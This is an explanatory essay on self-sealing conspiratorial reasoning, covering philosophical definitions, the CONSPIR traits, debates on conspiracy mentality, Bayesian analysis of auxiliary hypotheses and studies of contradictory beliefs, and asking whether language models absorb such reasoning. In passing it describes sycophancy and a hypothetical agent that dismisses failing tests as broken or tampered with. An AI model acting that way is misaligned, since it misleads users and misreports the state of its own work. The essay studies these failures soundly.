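# Do Language Models Learn the Self-Sealing Reasoning of Conspiracy Theories?

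## What sets self-sealing reasoning apart from a false belief?

Self-sealing reasoning means reinterpreting any evidence, including facts that count against a theory, so that the theory never loses support. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it mostly in people who believe conspiracy theories. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could have learned it too, because some of the human writing they learn from was produced by people who reasoned this way. Counting the false claims that models repeat isn't enough to show whether they did, because two people can hold the same false belief but respond differently to evidence against it.

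Two people can both believe that NASA faked the Moon landings and still respond differently to evidence against it. If a friend shows them photographs, taken from lunar orbit decades later, of the abandoned landing craft and the astronauts' footpaths, one might drop the idea. The other might reply that NASA planted the pictures, and that an agency with nothing to hide would hardly go to so much trouble. Both would have given a pollster the same answer the day before. In a YouGov poll 52 years after the first landing, 12% of American adults called it definitely or probably fake, and The National (2026) cites a 2022 University of New Hampshire survey that put the figure at 10%. Neither poll measured how many of these people would change their minds on seeing the photographs.

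In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, the philosopher Napolitano (2021) defines a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief, in which the believer takes the conspiracy itself as grounds for dismissing any evidence against it. The same story can therefore be a conspiracy theory for one person and an ordinary mistake for another. Suppose someone thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies have hidden the proof. Their belief is not sealed if they would waver on learning that the original source was unreliable, or when acupuncture failed to cure their flu. Only evidence that people could meet in normal life counts, so a belief is still sealed if only time travel or an all-knowing oracle would change the believer's mind.

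Not every philosopher accepts this definition. Duetz (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, argues that it fails by Napolitano's own standards of fit with ordinary language and usefulness for research. Duetz defends the neutral view that a conspiracy theory is simply a theory about a conspiracy. Much of this dispute is about what the term "conspiracy theory" should mean. Using separate terms avoids this problem, with "conspiracy theory" for what a person believes and "self-sealing reasoning" for how that person treats the evidence.

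### Conspiracies, conspiracy theories and conspiracy mentality

*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) defines a conspiracy as a secret plan that at least two people carry out together to achieve some result. Friends who plan a surprise birthday party meet this definition. A conspiracy theory is the belief that a conspiracy has taken place and that it is of public interest but not public knowledge. Douglas and Sutton infer from this that conspiracy theories contradict the accepted version of events, usually allege harmful or forbidden acts, and attribute large events to the plans of a few people where others might see impersonal forces.

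The definition doesn't require a conspiracy theory to be false. Douglas and Sutton hold only that such theories are more likely to be false than other beliefs. Secret plots leave fewer traces than public decisions, and a large plot that runs for years gives many people the chance to talk. Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, tobacco companies deceived the public about smoking, and the US National Security Agency secretly spied on civilian internet users. Lewandowsky and Cook (2020) point out in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* that internal documents, government investigations and whistleblowers exposed these cases.

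Self-sealing reasoning can support a true belief, as it did for someone who was sure of the surveillance years before any evidence appeared and would have stayed sure whatever the evidence. The Moon sceptic who changed their mind after seeing the photographs had reasoned in the ordinary way, even though their earlier belief was false.

Conspiracy mentality is broader than either. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) uses the term for a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots, whatever that person thinks of any particular theory. Respondents to its Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire rate the likelihood of five statements from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). People who answered in English gave an average of 8.1 to the statement that "politicians usually do not tell us the true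 motives for their decisions" and 4.7 to the statement that events which seem unconnected "are often the result of secret activities". These respondents were online volunteers, so the averages do not describe the general public, but they suggest that suspicion of politicians is too common to identify anyone as a conspiracy theorist.

The questionnaire also doesn't test how people respond to evidence, because none of its five items presents any. This limit matters for later experiments on language models. A person who deeply distrusts politicians can still quickly change their mind about the Moon when shown evidence, but they could get the same high score as someone who wouldn't.

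### The seven CONSPIR traits

Lewandowsky and Cook describe the reasoning more directly. They list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking, whose initials spell CONSPIR. Most of the examples below come from their handbook or from passages that Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected from online conspiracy articles for *CONSPIRED*.

| Trait | What the believer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
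| Contradictory | Accepts ideas that cannot both be true | Believing that someone murdered Princess Diana and that she faked her own death |
| Overriding suspicion | Distrusts the official account so completely that nothing outside the theory gets a hearing | Dismissing global warming as a scheme to enrich Al Gore and his friends |
| Nefarious intent | Assumes that the conspirators always mean harm | Claiming that huge numbers of occultists want whole peoples dead |
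| Something must be wrong | Gives up a claim that has failed but keeps the conclusion that the official account is a deception | Conceding that no wind moved the flag on the Moon, then insisting that NASA is lying about something else |
| Persecuted victim | Feels like both the target of a persecution and the hero who resists it | Warning that rich con artists prey on the public, and praising those who have seen through them |
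| Immune to evidence | Treats evidence against the theory as the conspirators' own work | Deciding, when the FBI clears a politician, that the FBI is in on the plot |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Finds a plan behind small accidents | Taking unbroken windows in the Pentagon after 9/11 as a sign that no airliner hit it |

The list is a teaching aid for educators and fact-checkers. It has no scoring rule, and its traits overlap. Bates and colleagues found "overriding suspicion" and "something must be wrong" so hard to tell apart in writing that they merged the two. Some traits are also harder to apply to language models than others, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to feel persecuted.

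Three properties are easier to look for in a model because a researcher can check for each of them in its writing. The first is absorbing counterevidence, which means treating a fact that should weaken the theory as support for it. The rules of probability allow this only within limits. The second is reading coincidence as design. The third is spreading from one topic to the next, which is not among the seven traits but which Lewandowsky and Cook describe elsewhere in the handbook. In what psychologists call a monological belief system, each conspiracy theory serves as evidence for the others. These properties need not occur together. A person may defend one self-sealing theory about the Moon and be sensible about vaccines, and Napolitano's definition deliberately covers single beliefs, not the believer's general character.

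### Does conspiracy mentality explain anything?

People who accept one conspiracy theory are more likely to accept others. Nera (2024), in *Analyzing the Causation Between Conspiracy Mentality and Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, doubts that psychologists have justified using conspiracy mentality to explain this. Nera argues that the explanation is circular if researchers treat the mentality and the belief in conspiracy theories as interchangeable, and a "black box" if they define the mentality merely as a disposition to believe conspiracy theories. The second explanation would be like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

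Roland Imhoff, one of the questionnaire's designers, replied in the same journal with *On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* (Imhoff, 2024). He grants that a black-box definition would be useless but denies that the field still relies on one. Distrust of elites and authorities is part of the concept, because the wording of the questionnaires implies it. Researchers have also discovered links that the wording does not imply. People with high scores trust others less in general, are slower to see a face as trustworthy, and tend to suspect bad intentions and secret coordination even behind everyday events. Imhoff compares the concept to extraversion. Phoning friends, feeling at ease with strangers and going out often are not logically connected, but they go together, and a psychologist who knows this can predict behaviour that no item on the test mentions.

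Imhoff also argues that questionnaires about specific theories tend to list implausible ones, so the frequent finding that conspiracy believers think less analytically may partly reflect the choice of items. Someone who believes that members of the Nixon administration plotted a break-in also believes in a conspiracy, and has good evidence for it. If Imhoff is right, a high conspiracy mentality doesn't prove that a person reasons badly.

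Sutton, Douglas and Trella (2024), in *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, mostly agree with Nera. They quote earlier papers in which Imhoff and colleagues describe conspiracy mentality at one point as the general tendency to endorse conspiracy theories and at another as the cause of that tendency. They object that it cannot coherently be both, and add that a person could score above the midpoint of the questionnaire without believing any conspiracy theory.

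The evidence is mixed on whether conspiracy mentality leads to belief in specific theories or the reverse. Pummerer (2024), in *On Different Operationalizations and Conceptualizations of the Tendency to Believe in Conspiracy Theories*, cites experiments that strengthened belief in one theory without changing conspiracy mentality. Trella, Sutton and Douglas (2024), in *Semantic and Causal Relations Between the Conspiracy Mentality and Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, concluded from their own experiments that the influence probably runs both ways. The journal's editorial, *Not All Conspiracy Theories Are Created Equal* (2024), describes a study in which Strömbäck and colleagues surveyed the same people three times. Changes in a person's general mindset predicted later changes in their specific beliefs better than the reverse.

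That survey is the best evidence for Imhoff's position, since the mentality could hardly precede the beliefs if it were just another name for them. But the survey does not show what the mentality consists of, which was Nera's main complaint. In a closing reply, Nera (2024) suggests treating it as a worldview, a set of assumptions about how the world works. The worldview would influence how a person interprets new events, and a convincing theory about one event could in turn strengthen the worldview.

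The tendency to believe conspiracy theories may also not be a single trait. In *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*, Denovan, Dagnall and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to another questionnaire from 2,987 people in the United Kingdom. They found five dimensions, including government crimes, hidden contact with aliens and the suppression of information. The five were strongly related, but a single total would hide the differences between them. These problems call for caution in giving such a questionnaire to a language model. The score would describe the model's answers, but it wouldn't show where they came from or how the model responds to contrary evidence.

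### What "belief" means for a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, which includes both conspiracy forums and articles that debunk them. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite and accurate answers. Either stage could in principle teach the model a style of reasoning.

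A persona is a character that a model plays because of instructions in a prompt or earlier training. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. It may omit things that influenced the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. When the user believes in a plot, sycophancy can easily be mistaken for conspiratorial reasoning, even though the same model might have agreed as readily with a sceptic. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

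It is unclear whether a language model has anything like a human conviction, but the question of self-sealing reasoning does not depend on it. A model's "belief" can mean a stable pattern in what the model asserts and does. Suppose a model states that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 when a user asks directly, relies on that fact in an essay about the Cold War, and still affirms it after the user rewords the question. In this sense, the model believes it. If the answer changes with each rewording, the model has no belief about the landing, whether self-sealing or not.

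Napolitano's test fits this usage well because it concerns how a believer responds to evidence and can be applied without access to anyone's inner life. A researcher can give a model a theory, present facts that count against it, and record whether the model becomes less confident and, if not, what reasons it gives.

### Imitation, default and unprompted slip

People who worry about conspiratorial language models may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

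The weakest claim is that a model can imitate the style on request. Bates and colleagues asked six models to make conspiracy passages sound journalistic, and the models often reproduced the conspiratorial framing. This is a safety concern because it helps anyone who wants to spread such material. But the researchers requested the rewrites and gave the models passages that already contained the reasoning, so the result reveals little about how the models reason on their own. People can also produce the style without believing what they write. Lewandowsky and Cook note that governments and political campaigners sometimes build or amplify conspiracy theories for strategic reasons.

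A stronger claim is that a model shows the style by default, leaning towards explanations that involve hidden plots in its ordinary answers, with no persona and no hint from the user. Testing this requires neutral questions on many subjects, including some where a conspiracy really happened. Without those cases, a model that had only learned to deny every plot would look like a careful reasoner.

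The remaining claim is that a model uses self-sealing reasoning without being prompted to. Such a model might answer every neutral question sensibly and still start protecting a theory from contrary evidence halfway through a long conversation or a difficult task. Suppose an agent has concluded that its program works. When a test fails, it concludes that the test is broken, and when a second test fails, it treats this as a sign that someone has tampered with the whole set. A questionnaire at the start of the session would have missed this. To detect it, a researcher needs a full record of the information the model had at each step and what it wrote and did next, and must judge whether the failed tests gave it good reason to revise its conclusion.

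## How does a theory absorb the evidence against it?

A theory can survive evidence against it if another assumption explains that evidence. Philosophers call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis. For example, if someone bribed the investigators, a plot could be real even though an inquiry found no trace of it. Investigators do sometimes take bribes, so suspecting it isn't necessarily bad reasoning. A short calculation shows how much such an assumption can protect a theory and how much needing it should count against the theory.

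### A plot, an inquiry and a side assumption

Suppose a mayor dies in a car crash, and a local resident considers the hypothesis (H) that city officials plotted to kill the mayor. The resident's credence in H, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.2. The plotters might also control the official inquiry (A), and the resident gives this a probability of 0.5 if H is true. The inquiry then clears everyone (E).

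If there was a plot and the plotters controlled the inquiry, it would clear everyone with a probability of 0.95. An independent inquiry into a real plot would clear everyone with a probability of 0.1. If there was no plot, the inquiry would clear everyone with a probability of 0.9 rather than 1, because honest investigators occasionally accuse the innocent.

The resident first works out how likely a clearance was if the plot is real, written P(E | H), by averaging over the two kinds of inquiry:

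P(E | H) = (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.525

The overall probability of a clearance, with or without a plot, is:

P(E) = (0.2 × 0.525) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.825

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new credence in the plot:

P(H | E) = (0.2 × 0.525) / 0.825 ≈ 0.127

The same rule gives the new probability that the plotters, if they exist, control the inquiry:

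P(A | H and E) = (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.525 ≈ 0.905

The clearance lowers the resident's credence in the plot, as it should, but it also shifts most of the remaining credence to a plot with a captured inquiry. Before the clearance, the credence of 0.2 was split equally between a plot with a captured inquiry and a plot with an independent one. Afterwards, about 0.115 belongs to the captured version and only 0.012 to the independent one.

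Suppose that a second inquiry also clears everyone, and that plotters who controlled the first would also control the second. The resident's credence in H then falls only to about 0.123. The first report reduced it by more than a third, and the second by about 3% of what was left. The resident has become much harder to persuade while following the rules of probability exactly.

If another resident had been almost sure from the start that any plotters would control the inquiry, with A at 0.95, the first clearance would barely change their beliefs.

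| | H, if A starts at 0.5 | A given H | H, if A starts at 0.95 | A given H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any inquiry | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.950 |
| After one clearance | 0.127 | 0.905 | 0.201 | 0.994 |
| After two clearances | 0.123 | 0.989 | 0.209 | 0.999 |

In the last two columns, the credence in H rises slightly. A captured inquiry clears people a little more reliably (0.95) than an honest inquiry clears the innocent (0.9), so each clearance is weak evidence of capture. The first resident's credence would also start to rise with the third clearance and return to 0.2 after about thirteen. That recovery depends on honest inquiries making their mistakes independently, which real ones may not do.

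### Opposite outcomes cannot both support a theory

Evidence that appears to count against a plot can therefore count slightly in its favour. But there is a limit, because the resident's credence before the inquiry must equal the average of the credences that the possible results would produce, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

An average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it, so if a clearance would raise the credence, an accusation must lower it. For the resident who began with A at 0.5, a clearance lowers the credence from 0.2 to 0.127, and an accusation would have raised it to about 0.543. For the resident who began with A at 0.95, a clearance raises it to 0.201, so an accusation must lower it, to about 0.188. Plotters who almost certainly control an inquiry would be unlikely to let it accuse anyone, so an accusation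 should make the plot slightly less believable to this resident. Most people in that position would instead say the accusation proved them right.

Denials and confessions work the same way. If the officials must either deny the plot or confess to it, and the resident takes a denial as support for the plot, then a confession has to count against it. If the officials can also stay silent, it is still true that if one response would raise the resident's credence in the plot, at least one other must lower it. Someone who would treat a denial as suspicious, silence as more suspicious and a confession as proof has made a mistake whichever happens, because if every possible answer would make the plot more likely, they had no reason to wait for the answer before believing in it more.

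Innocent officials nearly always deny wrongdoing, so a denial is at most weak evidence of guilt. Even if the plotters were certain to secure a clearance, it would raise the resident's credence in the plot only from 0.2 to about 0.217. Napolitano goes further and doubts that evidence which seems to contradict a conspiracy could ever support it, since it is hard to imagine a case where that evidence is more likely if the conspiracy exists than if it doesn't. The mayor example is such a case, though the support is very weak.

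People break the rule more easily when they interpret details after the event. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) discusses Jim Keith's book about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which lists reasons to doubt that Timothy McVeigh was guilty. One is that the police stopped McVeigh in a car without licence plates, which Keith thinks a fleeing bomber would have avoided. That may be right, but then proper plates would have had to count, at least slightly, as evidence of McVeigh's guilt. A reader can test the argument by asking whether Keith would have accepted that, and an experimenter can do much the same with a language model by reversing the evidence. The Martingale Score, which measures how models revise their beliefs, relies on a consequence of the same rule, that a coherent reasoner cannot predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs.

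### The cost of an assumption added afterwards

The arithmetic allows a person to start with A at 0.95, provided they have grounds for it. More often, the resident has hardly thought about who controls the inquiry until the report comes out. They then decide that the plotters obviously controlled it, and judge the report as if they had believed this all along. Their credence in the plot stays at about 0.201, when it should have dropped to 0.127.

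The resident's mistake is to use the report twice. The report is a reason to raise A, and the proper calculation raises it to 0.905. But the same calculation also lowers H, and the resident can't accept one change without the other. By putting the new value of A back at the start, the resident uses the assumption to protect H without accepting that it fell.

Adding an assumption to a story can lower its prior probability, the probability it had before the evidence arrived, but can never raise it. Suppose the plot alone has a prior probability of 0.2, and the story also assumes that the plotters controlled the inquiry, that the local newspaper stayed silent and that the state police joined in. If each of these three assumptions has a probability of 0.5 given the plot and the assumptions before it, the complete story has a prior probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. Someone who adds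 the assumptions one at a time, as each objection comes up, may think the story is still as likely as it seemed at the beginning.

How much a single assumption covers also matters. The second clearance had so little effect because one assumption covered both inquiries. If a foreign court had carried out the second inquiry, and the resident had given the plotters' control over it a separate probability of 0.5, the second clearance would have lowered H to about 0.078. A believer who says that "they" control everything avoids this drop by treating many separate assumptions as one.

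Philosophers who study pseudoscience distinguish between immunizing strategies and epistemic defence mechanisms. An immunizing strategy is an argument that a defender brings in from outside a belief system to protect it. For example, a prophet whose date for the end of the world has passed might explain that the date was symbolic. An epistemic defence mechanism is a feature of the belief system itself that has the same effect, such as a conspiracy theory's assumption from the outset that the plotters forge evidence. Including such an assumption from the start is more honest in one respect, since anyone can see it and ask how likely it was. But people who state an assumption openly can still give it far too high a probability.

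### When it is rational to protect a core belief

Scientists also protect their theories with auxiliary hypotheses, sometimes very successfully. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the difference, and a year later observers found the planet, Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also deviated from the predictions. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

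Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses these cases to ask when it is rational to blame an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the central one. The difficulty goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but the failure doesn't identify which. Gershman's answer is to divide the blame by probability. Let h be the central hypothesis, a the auxiliary that leads to the failed prediction, and d the observation. In the case of Uranus, h is Newton's theory and a is the assumption that there are no undiscovered planets nearby. If d rules out the combination of h and a but fits every other possibility equally well, then:

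P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose an auxiliary hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and the evidence shows that it and the central hypothesis can't both be true. A central hypothesis that starts at 0.9 falls only to about 0.82, a loss of 9%, while one that starts at 0.2 falls to about 0.11, a loss of 44%. An astronomer of the 1840s had good reason to be confident in Newton's theory, which had predicted the movements of the other planets well, and so to doubt that the list of planets was complete before doubting the theory. Gershman concludes that resistance to contrary evidence is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

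However, the formula takes the starting credence as given, so someone who gives a plot a credence of 0.9 for no good reason gets the same protection as the astronomer. Revising a belief coherently doesn't justify the initial confidence in it. Gershman also says it is an open question whether people reason this way, since a wish to keep a comfortable belief could produce similar behaviour.

Some experiments suggest that people take tampering into account. In one that Gershman helped run, volunteers played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one condition, the researchers told them that a bandit sometimes replaced whatever was in the mine with rocks, and in another, that a generous tycoon sometimes replaced it with gold. The volunteers learned less from finding rocks in the bandit condition than in the tycoon one. They were right to, because rocks left by a bandit reveal little about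 the mine. A person who believes in a cover-up discounts an official report for the same reason, but the volunteers knew that the bandit was real.

Two people with different auxiliary hypotheses can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Psychologists long took this as proof of irrationality. Gershman cites later work by Jern and colleagues showing that it could be rational if the readers suspected researchers of bias. An unwelcome study would then increase their suspicion instead of changing their opinion. An observer would have to know what the readers assumed about researchers, and why, before calling their reasoning self-sealing.

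### Sealed theories and sealed believers

*Conspiracy Theories* (2009) made self-sealing a prominent idea in discussions of public policy. Sunstein and Vermeule argue in it that conspiracy theories are unusually hard to correct because believers attribute so much power to the plotters. To a believer, anyone who rebuts the theory might be working for the plotters or deceived by them, and a government denial is another trick. Misinformation that involves no plotters, such as the belief that long exposure to sunlight is healthy, is easier to correct with credible public information.

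Sunstein and Vermeule attribute most believers' conspiracy theories to a "crippled epistemology", meaning that a person knows very little about a subject and has learned it from a few bad sources. They don't regard most believers as mentally ill or even irrational, since someone in an isolated group may be responding sensibly to what the other members say. To break that isolation, they proposed "cognitive infiltration", in which government would introduce new information into extremist groups. But a member who discovered undisclosed officials in the group would have real evidence that the government was secretly working against it.

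Sunstein and Vermeule's argument also depends on which theories they mean. They say they are concerned only with theories that are false, harmful and unjustified, but they often write about "conspiracy theories" in general. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that they switch between two meanings of the term, which makes it easy to treat all conspiracy theories as objectionable.

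Napolitano avoids this problem by treating self-sealing as a property of the believer. In terms of probability, a belief in a conspiracy C is self-insulated if P(C | E) = P(C) for any counterevidence E that the person might meet in normal life. A coherent person could hold such a belief in two ways. They could be completely certain of C, since no evidence can change a probability of 1, but nobody can reasonably be certain that a secret plot exists. Or they could consider all the evidence equally likely whether or not the plot is real, which would make it irrelevant. In the mayor example, a clearance becomes irrelevant when A is about 0.94.

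Making every piece of evidence irrelevant is much harder, and Napolitano argues that only a very vague theory could do it. She compares two versions of the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. The vague version holds only that some group was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth. It fits any finding, but it predicts nothing and so explains little. The specific version holds that officials destroyed the towers by planting nano-thermite, an explosive material, in the steel beams. This predicts residue at the site, so the lack of enough residue counts against it. A believer can reply that someone falsified the tests, but must then either accept that this extra assumption weakens the theory or move towards the vague version. Napolitano concludes that the facts of a plot can never justify complete insulation, so a completely insulated belief must be explained by something about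 the person who holds it.

The argument is convincing about beliefs that nothing could change, but it is less clear how many people hold such beliefs. Napolitano's main support is the familiar frustration of seeing a conspiracy theorist dismiss every piece of evidence. But people rarely concede in the middle of an argument on any subject, and a person who rejects ten objections may still have become less confident. She does allow for partial insulation, in which evidence can lower a person's confidence to a certain point but no further. Detecting that would require measuring the person's confidence repeatedly, which people don't do in an ordinary argument.

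### Real plotters hide evidence

Keeley set out the opposing case ten years before Sunstein and Vermeule. He agrees that conspiracy theories are peculiar, because their supporters treat evidence against them as evidence for them. But he points out that this is less arbitrary than it looks. Unlike a physicist studying electrons, a detective investigating powerful people can't safely assume that they aren't trying to mislead anyone. If there is a plot, someone has a motive and perhaps the means to spread false information, and an investigator who gave up at the first contrary evidence would help them succeed. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* makes a similar case for the believer, arguing that anyone who accepts that powerful plotters are hiding should expect them to plant false evidence.

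Some conspiracies are real. Keeley cites Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Anyone who had accepted official denials as refutation would have dropped both investigations too early. Sunstein and Vermeule add that the CIA gave people LSD in the 1950s as part of MKULTRA, its research into mind control, and that senior US defence officials proposed staging terrorist attacks and blaming them on Cuba, although nobody carried out the plan. In the summer of 1972, while reporters were investigating Watergate, the plotters really were trying to control the official inquiry. Six days after the burglars' arrest, President Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to limit its investigation, as his own recordings later proved.

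For these reasons Keeley denies that anyone can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones by definition alone. The philosopher David Hume tried to show that no evidence could ever justify belief in a miracle, but Keeley sees no equivalent argument against belief in conspiracies. The official account of the Oklahoma City bombing itself describes a conspiracy in which McVeigh planned the attack with others.

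Many philosophers have adopted this view, which they call particularism, that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Particularists usually define conspiracy theories neutrally, a definition that Dentith defends in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, as does Duetz. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) extends particularism to official explanations, on the grounds that people can also forge the appearance of official authority and mislead both experts and the public.

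Boudry (2022) argues against particularism in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, holding that some general suspicion of conspiracy theories is justified. He considers a theory unfounded once believers can save it only by making the plotters impossibly clever and powerful, and he thinks this has happened to almost all the popular ones. Noordhof (2025) takes a more moderate position in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*. He identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularists can't accept even this claim.

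Much of the disagreement is about the starting credence, the 0.2 in the mayor example. A person who knows nothing else about an alleged plot can reasonably consider how often such allegations prove true. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that this depends on the society. Large secrets are hard to keep where the press is free and institutions check one another, and people living under a dictatorship have much better reason to distrust official denials. But once someone produces a bank record or a tape, a general suspicion of conspiracy theories should count for much less than that evidence. The particularists are right that unfalsifiability alone doesn't condemn a theory, and Napolitano is right that a person who would dismiss any possible evidence is being irrational. These claims are compatible because the first is about theories and the second is about how people hold them.

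### Warranted suspicion

A person is justified in suspecting a cover-up when they have evidence for it besides the fact that it would save their theory, and when some ordinary discovery would still make them less confident. Supporters of a sealed theory meet neither condition. They infer the cover-up from the absence of proof, and when one version of the theory fails, they claim the plot is larger.

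Gershman describes a model case from the 1920s, when two groups of physicists disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw the flashes of light that such particles would cause, and Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested the suspicion that Pettersson's laboratory was unreliable, rather than simply declaring it so. He had Pettersson's assistants count flashes in conditions where no particles could appear. They reported just as many as before, which confirmed the suspicion, though the test could have refuted it.

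The Oklahoma City case is less clear. According to one popular theory, federal agents were watching the bombers, failed to stop them and then hid their incompetence. Keeley doesn't endorse it but finds it not entirely implausible, because undercover agents had encouraged crimes before and law-enforcement agencies had covered up mistakes. These precedents give the side assumption some independent support, but they don't show that anything similar happened in Oklahoma City.

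As a plot grows, it needs more people to stay silent, and the believer has to distrust more of the sources their other beliefs depend on. Sunstein and Vermeule, following Keeley, note that a government plot behind 9/11 would have had to include or deceive the official commission, congressional leaders, the FBI and the press. Someone who distrusts all of these has little reason to trust the news reports the theory started from. Keeley thinks a theory becomes unwarranted when believing it requires "more skepticism than we can stomach". He offers no formula for finding that point, and says the best people can do is follow a theory over time and reach some consensus on when it has gone too far.

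A single reply therefore rarely shows whether someone's reasoning is sealed. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" may come from a good detective or from a person whom nothing could persuade, and we can tell them apart only by how they respond to further evidence, including evidence that favours the theory. The same goes for an agent that blames a failed test on a fault in the test. Tests do have faults, and the agent can check for one as Chadwick did, by running the test on a program that already works. If that program passes, the agent has lost its main reason for blaming the test and should become less confident in its own program, rather than suspect that someone tampered with the result.

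## Does one conspiracy belief bring others with it?

A believer can also defend one theory by pointing to another. Someone who is sure that NASA faked the Moon landings may find it easier to believe that the government is hiding aliens, and that cover-up would give NASA another reason to lie. Beliefs that support each other in this way form a monological belief system. If language models have learned this habit from human writing, a false belief about one subject could lead them to false beliefs about others. So it matters whether one conspiracy belief leads people to others or the beliefs merely tend to occur together.

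### Goertzel's survey

In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Goertzel (1994) applied the idea of a monological belief system to the results of a telephone survey. In April 1992, students phoned 348 randomly selected residents of southwestern New Jersey and asked them about ten theories. Most respondents believed several. Sixty-nine percent thought it likely that a conspiracy had killed President Kennedy, and 41% thought it at least probable that the Air Force was hiding evidence of flying saucers. Only about 6% believed none of the ten.

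People who believed one theory were more likely to believe others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0 means one answer doesn't help predict another. The belief that the government had put drugs into inner cities had a correlation of 0.34 with the belief that Anita Hill was part of a plot against the judge Clarence Thomas, although the two have no obvious connection. Some beliefs were almost unrelated, such as those about flying saucers and a Japanese plot against the American economy (0.03). A single statistical factor accounted for about 38% of the variation in the answers.

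Ted Goertzel took the term "monological" from a mathematical model of belief systems by Benjamin Goertzel. A monological system responds little to the world around it, unlike a dialogical one. Conspiracy theories are useful in a monological system because they instantly explain any new fact that might threaten it, and the more of them a person accepts, the more plausible the next one seems. Ted Goertzel didn't think all conspiracy theorists reason this way. Some gather extensive evidence for a single theory, and a few give it up when the evidence goes against it.

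The survey couldn't distinguish between these kinds of respondent, because it recorded only what people believed on one occasion. Goertzel criticised researchers studying authoritarianism for asking people what they believed and then assuming a psychological process that nobody had measured. The same objection applies to his survey.

His main example doesn't clearly involve bad reasoning either. Black Americans were more likely to know about the Tuskegee experiments, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. Goertzel thought this made them readier to believe that AIDS was a plot too. But a proven abuse is a good reason to consider a similar allegation somewhat more likely from the start. In a later study, people who believed real-world conspiracy theories were also more inclined to believe one that the researchers had invented. Hagen (2018),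 in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, likewise finds nothing unusual in the reasoning that probably led them to do so.

### Dead and alive at the same time

Theories that contradict each other can't be evidence for each other, so researchers can use them to test Goertzel's idea. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 British psychology students about the death of Princess Diana. The more strongly students believed that she had faked her death, the more they tended to believe that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her (correlation 0.25). The link between a faked death and murder by rogue British agents was weaker (0.15) and could have been due to chance. Students who suspected rogue agents tended to reject the statement that her death was an accident, so the students weren't simply agreeing with everything.

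In a second study, 102 students answered questions about Osama bin Laden in the weeks after American forces killed him in 2011. Belief that he was dead before the raid correlated at 0.21 with belief that he was still alive. The students also rated how much they agreed that the Obama administration was hiding something important about the raid. Once Wood and colleagues took this suspicion into account, belief in one theory no longer predicted belief in the other. They concluded that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others because a broader distrust of the authorities makes each theory seem more plausible, not because the theories directly support one another.

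Other researchers often cited these results as proof that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions, and the Diana example became the standard illustration of the first CONSPIR trait. But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. A student who thinks Diana died in an ordinary car accident will strongly disagree both that she was murdered and that she faked her death. Enough such students will produce a positive correlation by themselves. In the Diana study, average agreement that she had faked her death was only 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, so nearly everyone rejected it.

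van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants rated pairs of contradictory theories and also said whether they believed the official account. Combining four studies, the researchers found the familiar positive correlation among all participants (0.40) and among those who believed the official account (0.43). Among those who rejected it, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). It was more clearly negative (−0.25) when one theory implied that a person was dead and the other that the same person was alive, or had been at the time.

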